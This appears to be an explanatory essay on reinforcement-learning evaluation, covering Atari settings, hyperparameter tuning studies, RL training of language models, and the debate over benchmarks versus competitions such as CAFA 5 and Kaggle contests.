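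Earlier researchers had tried a milder fix, making the agent wait a random number of frames before acting. This doesn't stop the Brute, because everything after the wait is still predictable, and in Freeway the wait has no effect.

Sticky actions protect against memorised action sequences but little else. *RobocupGym* (2024) points out that every episode of an Atari game starts in the same or nearly the same configuration, so agents need little ability to generalise. Researchers can still tailor an algorithm to the 60 or so games in the suite.

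### Which games, for how long, with which settings

Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, its improved successor, on different selections of Atari games, training each algorithm five times per game. The ranking could change dramatically depending on which games were used. Researchers often use only some of the games to save computing time, and they don't all choose the same ones.

Run lengths vary even more. Some papers still use 200 million frames, while a popular short version uses 400,000. The developers of the SimPLe algorithm reported that it beat Rainbow on the short version. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for short runs and found it significantly stronger, so the first comparison had mostly shown that settings chosen for a long run do badly in a short one.

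Some of the choices are hidden in software defaults. In a game with several lives, an episode can end when the agent loses its first life or its last. Castro found that four popular libraries are evenly split on which rule they use by default, and that the choice can have a large effect on DQN's score. Two papers' results for the same algorithm and game can therefore come from different tasks.

The same thing happens outside Atari. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, has two standard versions, one in Gym and one from DeepMind. Voelcker and colleagues trained algorithms on both, with 30 seeds each. In Gym's version, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment matched or beat SAC, a popular algorithm that doesn't learn one. In DeepMind's version, the two earned no reward, while SAC earned some. DeepMind's robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue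 after a fall. Making Gym's episodes continue after a fall too hurt only one of the two algorithms, so that difference can't explain the whole result.

A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, gets no reward for hopping and is supposed to discover a variety of skills. It had learned different ways of moving in Gym's version, but in DeepMind's it learned to fall into different poses and stay there. Gym's version ends a poor hopper's attempt early, and this evidently accounted for some of the movement that readers would have credited to the algorithm.

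The choice of which policy to report also matters, because agents often get worse as well as better during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the last policy, or the best one found in periodic checks, can fall well short of the best policy the agent had at any point. Machado and colleagues warn of the opposite error of reporting the highest score from a series of checks without testing that policy again.

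### What 160,000 training runs showed about tuning

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied these effects on a much larger scale. It covers offline learning, in which an algorithm gets a fixed set of recordings and can't practise in the environment, as on MineRL's recordings-only track. The researchers tested ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half the datasets came from continuous control problems, such as moving a robot arm, and half from tasks with a fixed list of actions, mostly Atari games. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 combinations of settings. This produced 162,864 policies and used nearly a million hours of processor time.

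The researchers first compared their tuned algorithms with the original developers' code, run with recommended settings, on 49 of the datasets. Tuning raised the scores substantially and changed the algorithms' ranking. The algorithm IQL, for example, overtook BCQ on both of the study's summary measures. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, had often come near the bottom of earlier comparisons. After tuning, it was closer to the middle on continuous control tasks, and a version that copies only the better recordings came first on Atari.

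The ranking changed considerably, partly because the leading algorithms were close to begin with. In 92% of the pairs, scores varied more between settings than between seeds, so researchers who run a few settings many times can get a precise estimate of how a badly tuned algorithm performs. In continuous control, trying 25 to 50 settings captured most of the available improvement, but the ranking took longer to settle than the scores.

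The choice of datasets could also decide the winner. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random selections from the 57 continuous control datasets and checked how often another algorithm beat the overall winner on both measures. This happened in about 25% of selections of 10 datasets and 15% of selections of 20. By searching through the selections, they could find one for each of three algorithms in which it clearly came first, using only 10 to 12 datasets, and an influential paper in this field had used 12. A competition prevents entrants from choosing tests that favour them, but the organisers' choice of tests can still decide who wins.

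Omi and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each dataset, the same practice that made the neural network agent in Patterson and colleagues' 2024 study look more reliable than it was. This allows a fair comparison between well-prepared algorithms, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a new problem. To partly address this, the researchers took the middle values of the settings that had worked best for six algorithms in other environments and used them unchanged in 25 new ones. On a scale where 1 is the level of the recorded play, the average of the middle half of the scores was 0.47 with a standard library's settings, 0.70 with the transferred settings, and 0.93 with full tuning. About half of the benefit of tuning therefore carried over to new environments, and the other half came from tuning on the environment itself.

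### Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as puzzles and mathematics. As with games, a rising score leaves it unclear whether the model has improved at anything beyond those problems.

Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, built 300 small puzzle environments and trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy practised on individual puzzles and the other on combinations, in which, for example, the answer to one puzzle becomes the input to the next. The first copy's reward rose faster and stayed higher throughout training, but on benchmarks that neither copy had trained on, its score rose from 49.2 to 50.4, while the second copy's rose to 51.9.

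The rewards alone are weak evidence, because the combined puzzles were harder and would be expected to give lower rewards. The results on the other benchmarks are better evidence, since the first copy's soon levelled off while the second copy's kept improving. Variety also mattered more than the number of puzzles. Combinations of only 50 puzzles gave 50.8, slightly more than all 300 did individually. The gains are small, but two larger models showed the same pattern.

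Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether held-out test questions are still informative about models trained with reinforcement learning. They trained one model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, which should have been a large advantage. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.04% after training on the training questions and 74.00% after training on the test questions. When they instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, the scores were 42.0% and 64.2%.

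Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can no longer separate good methods from better ones. Their next experiment counts against the more optimistic reading that the models learned something general through reinforcement learning and applied it equally well to new questions. They trained five models, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty level. The models had nearly identical average scores across all levels, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Testing on new questions of the same kind, like testing on new seeds from the same generator, had missed this weakness, which appeared once the researchers separated the results by difficulty.

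### The case against relying on benchmarks

Jordan and colleagues think researchers expect too much of benchmarks. The first of their two arguments is that reliable comparisons take too much computation. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks, enough to measure each algorithm's performance almost exactly. They then simulated studies with far fewer runs and checked how often the studies' error margins missed the true performance. With every task weighted equally, the margins became trustworthy only at around 100 runs per algorithm on each task. Highly cited papers have often used one, three or five. Going from five to 100 takes 20 times as much computation, which few people can manage when a single run takes hours or days.

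A stricter scheme chooses the weights so that no algorithm can come first just because the weighting happens to suit it. Under this scheme, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more.

Their second argument would hold even if computing were free. A benchmark shows which algorithm did well but not why, so it gives little guidance on what to try next. They recommend "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey, 35% of papers included such experiments. As an example, they compared ways of exploring a small maze of four rooms. One method gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and another starts it in places it has seldom visited. Restarting in particular produced good behaviour across much more of the maze, including places the agent would rarely reach from the normal start, so a final score from that start would not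 have revealed the difference.

The argument about computation is strongest when algorithms perform similarly. In Jordan and colleagues' results, well-separated algorithms were much easier to rank, and fewer than 1,000 runs are enough to see that the best Procgen entries beat the baseline by 0.4. The argument also applies mainly to comparisons of learning algorithms, where each run means training a new agent. Testing finished policies on more seeds, as the RoboEval organisers did, takes much less computation.

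One objection to the second argument is that a lesson from a four-room maze may not hold in a larger problem. Jordan and colleagues answer that researchers can choose questions that fit their budget. Someone who can do only one long run can pause it, briefly try several exploration methods from that point, and compare the effects. They would also still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside the controlled experiment. Castro largely agrees, and argues that Atari games still suit such experiments even though agents now play them so well that further gains are hard to find.

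### The case for competitions

Sculley and colleagues worry instead that a generative AI model may have trained on the test. To measure how well a model handles tasks it has never seen, they propose treating any test as leaked once someone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. By that rule, no published benchmark stays reliable. Competitions can avoid this problem because they keep producing new tasks, and many teams attempt each one at the same time, before it can leak. The host can also run the entries on its own machines without a network connection.

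Some contests go further and score entries against answers that don't exist at the time of submission. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime.

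Sculley and colleagues describe leaks in two contests. In one, which involved finding artificial signals in radio telescope data, the files' timestamps revealed the answers. The artificial signals could also be identified because their numerical precision differed from that of the real background. In the other, an earthquake contest, a research paper had already described the test data. They argue that thousands of competing teams find such leaks quickly, and that defences against deliberate cheating also protect honest researchers from accidents.

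They reply to several objections. One is that a deadline shuts out good late ideas. They answer that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest rarely improves on the best ones, so the entrants have probably extracted nearly everything the data can offer. Another is that only performance in real use counts. They accept this for highly specialised applications, but argue that without shared tests the field would lose common knowledge of why models succeed or fail.

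Their case is persuasive for contests like CAFA 5, but it fits many reinforcement learning contests badly because those reuse their tasks. MineRL set the same diamond task three years running, and BASALT announced its four tasks in advance. Even ARC-AGI-3 would partly fail the proposed rule, since ARC Prize sends its semi-private games to commercial models over the internet. The reply about combining submissions shows only that entrants had exhausted one dataset, not that their methods would work on another. Kaggle also has an obvious interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

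Jordan and colleagues' main objection would stand even if Sculley and colleagues are right about leaks, because a contest without leaks still only ranks its entries. Sculley and colleagues want researchers to combine results from many competitions, as medical researchers do with trials, which could show whether certain techniques keep winning. But to find out why an entry won, someone has to examine its parts, as the Flatland winners did with their planner.
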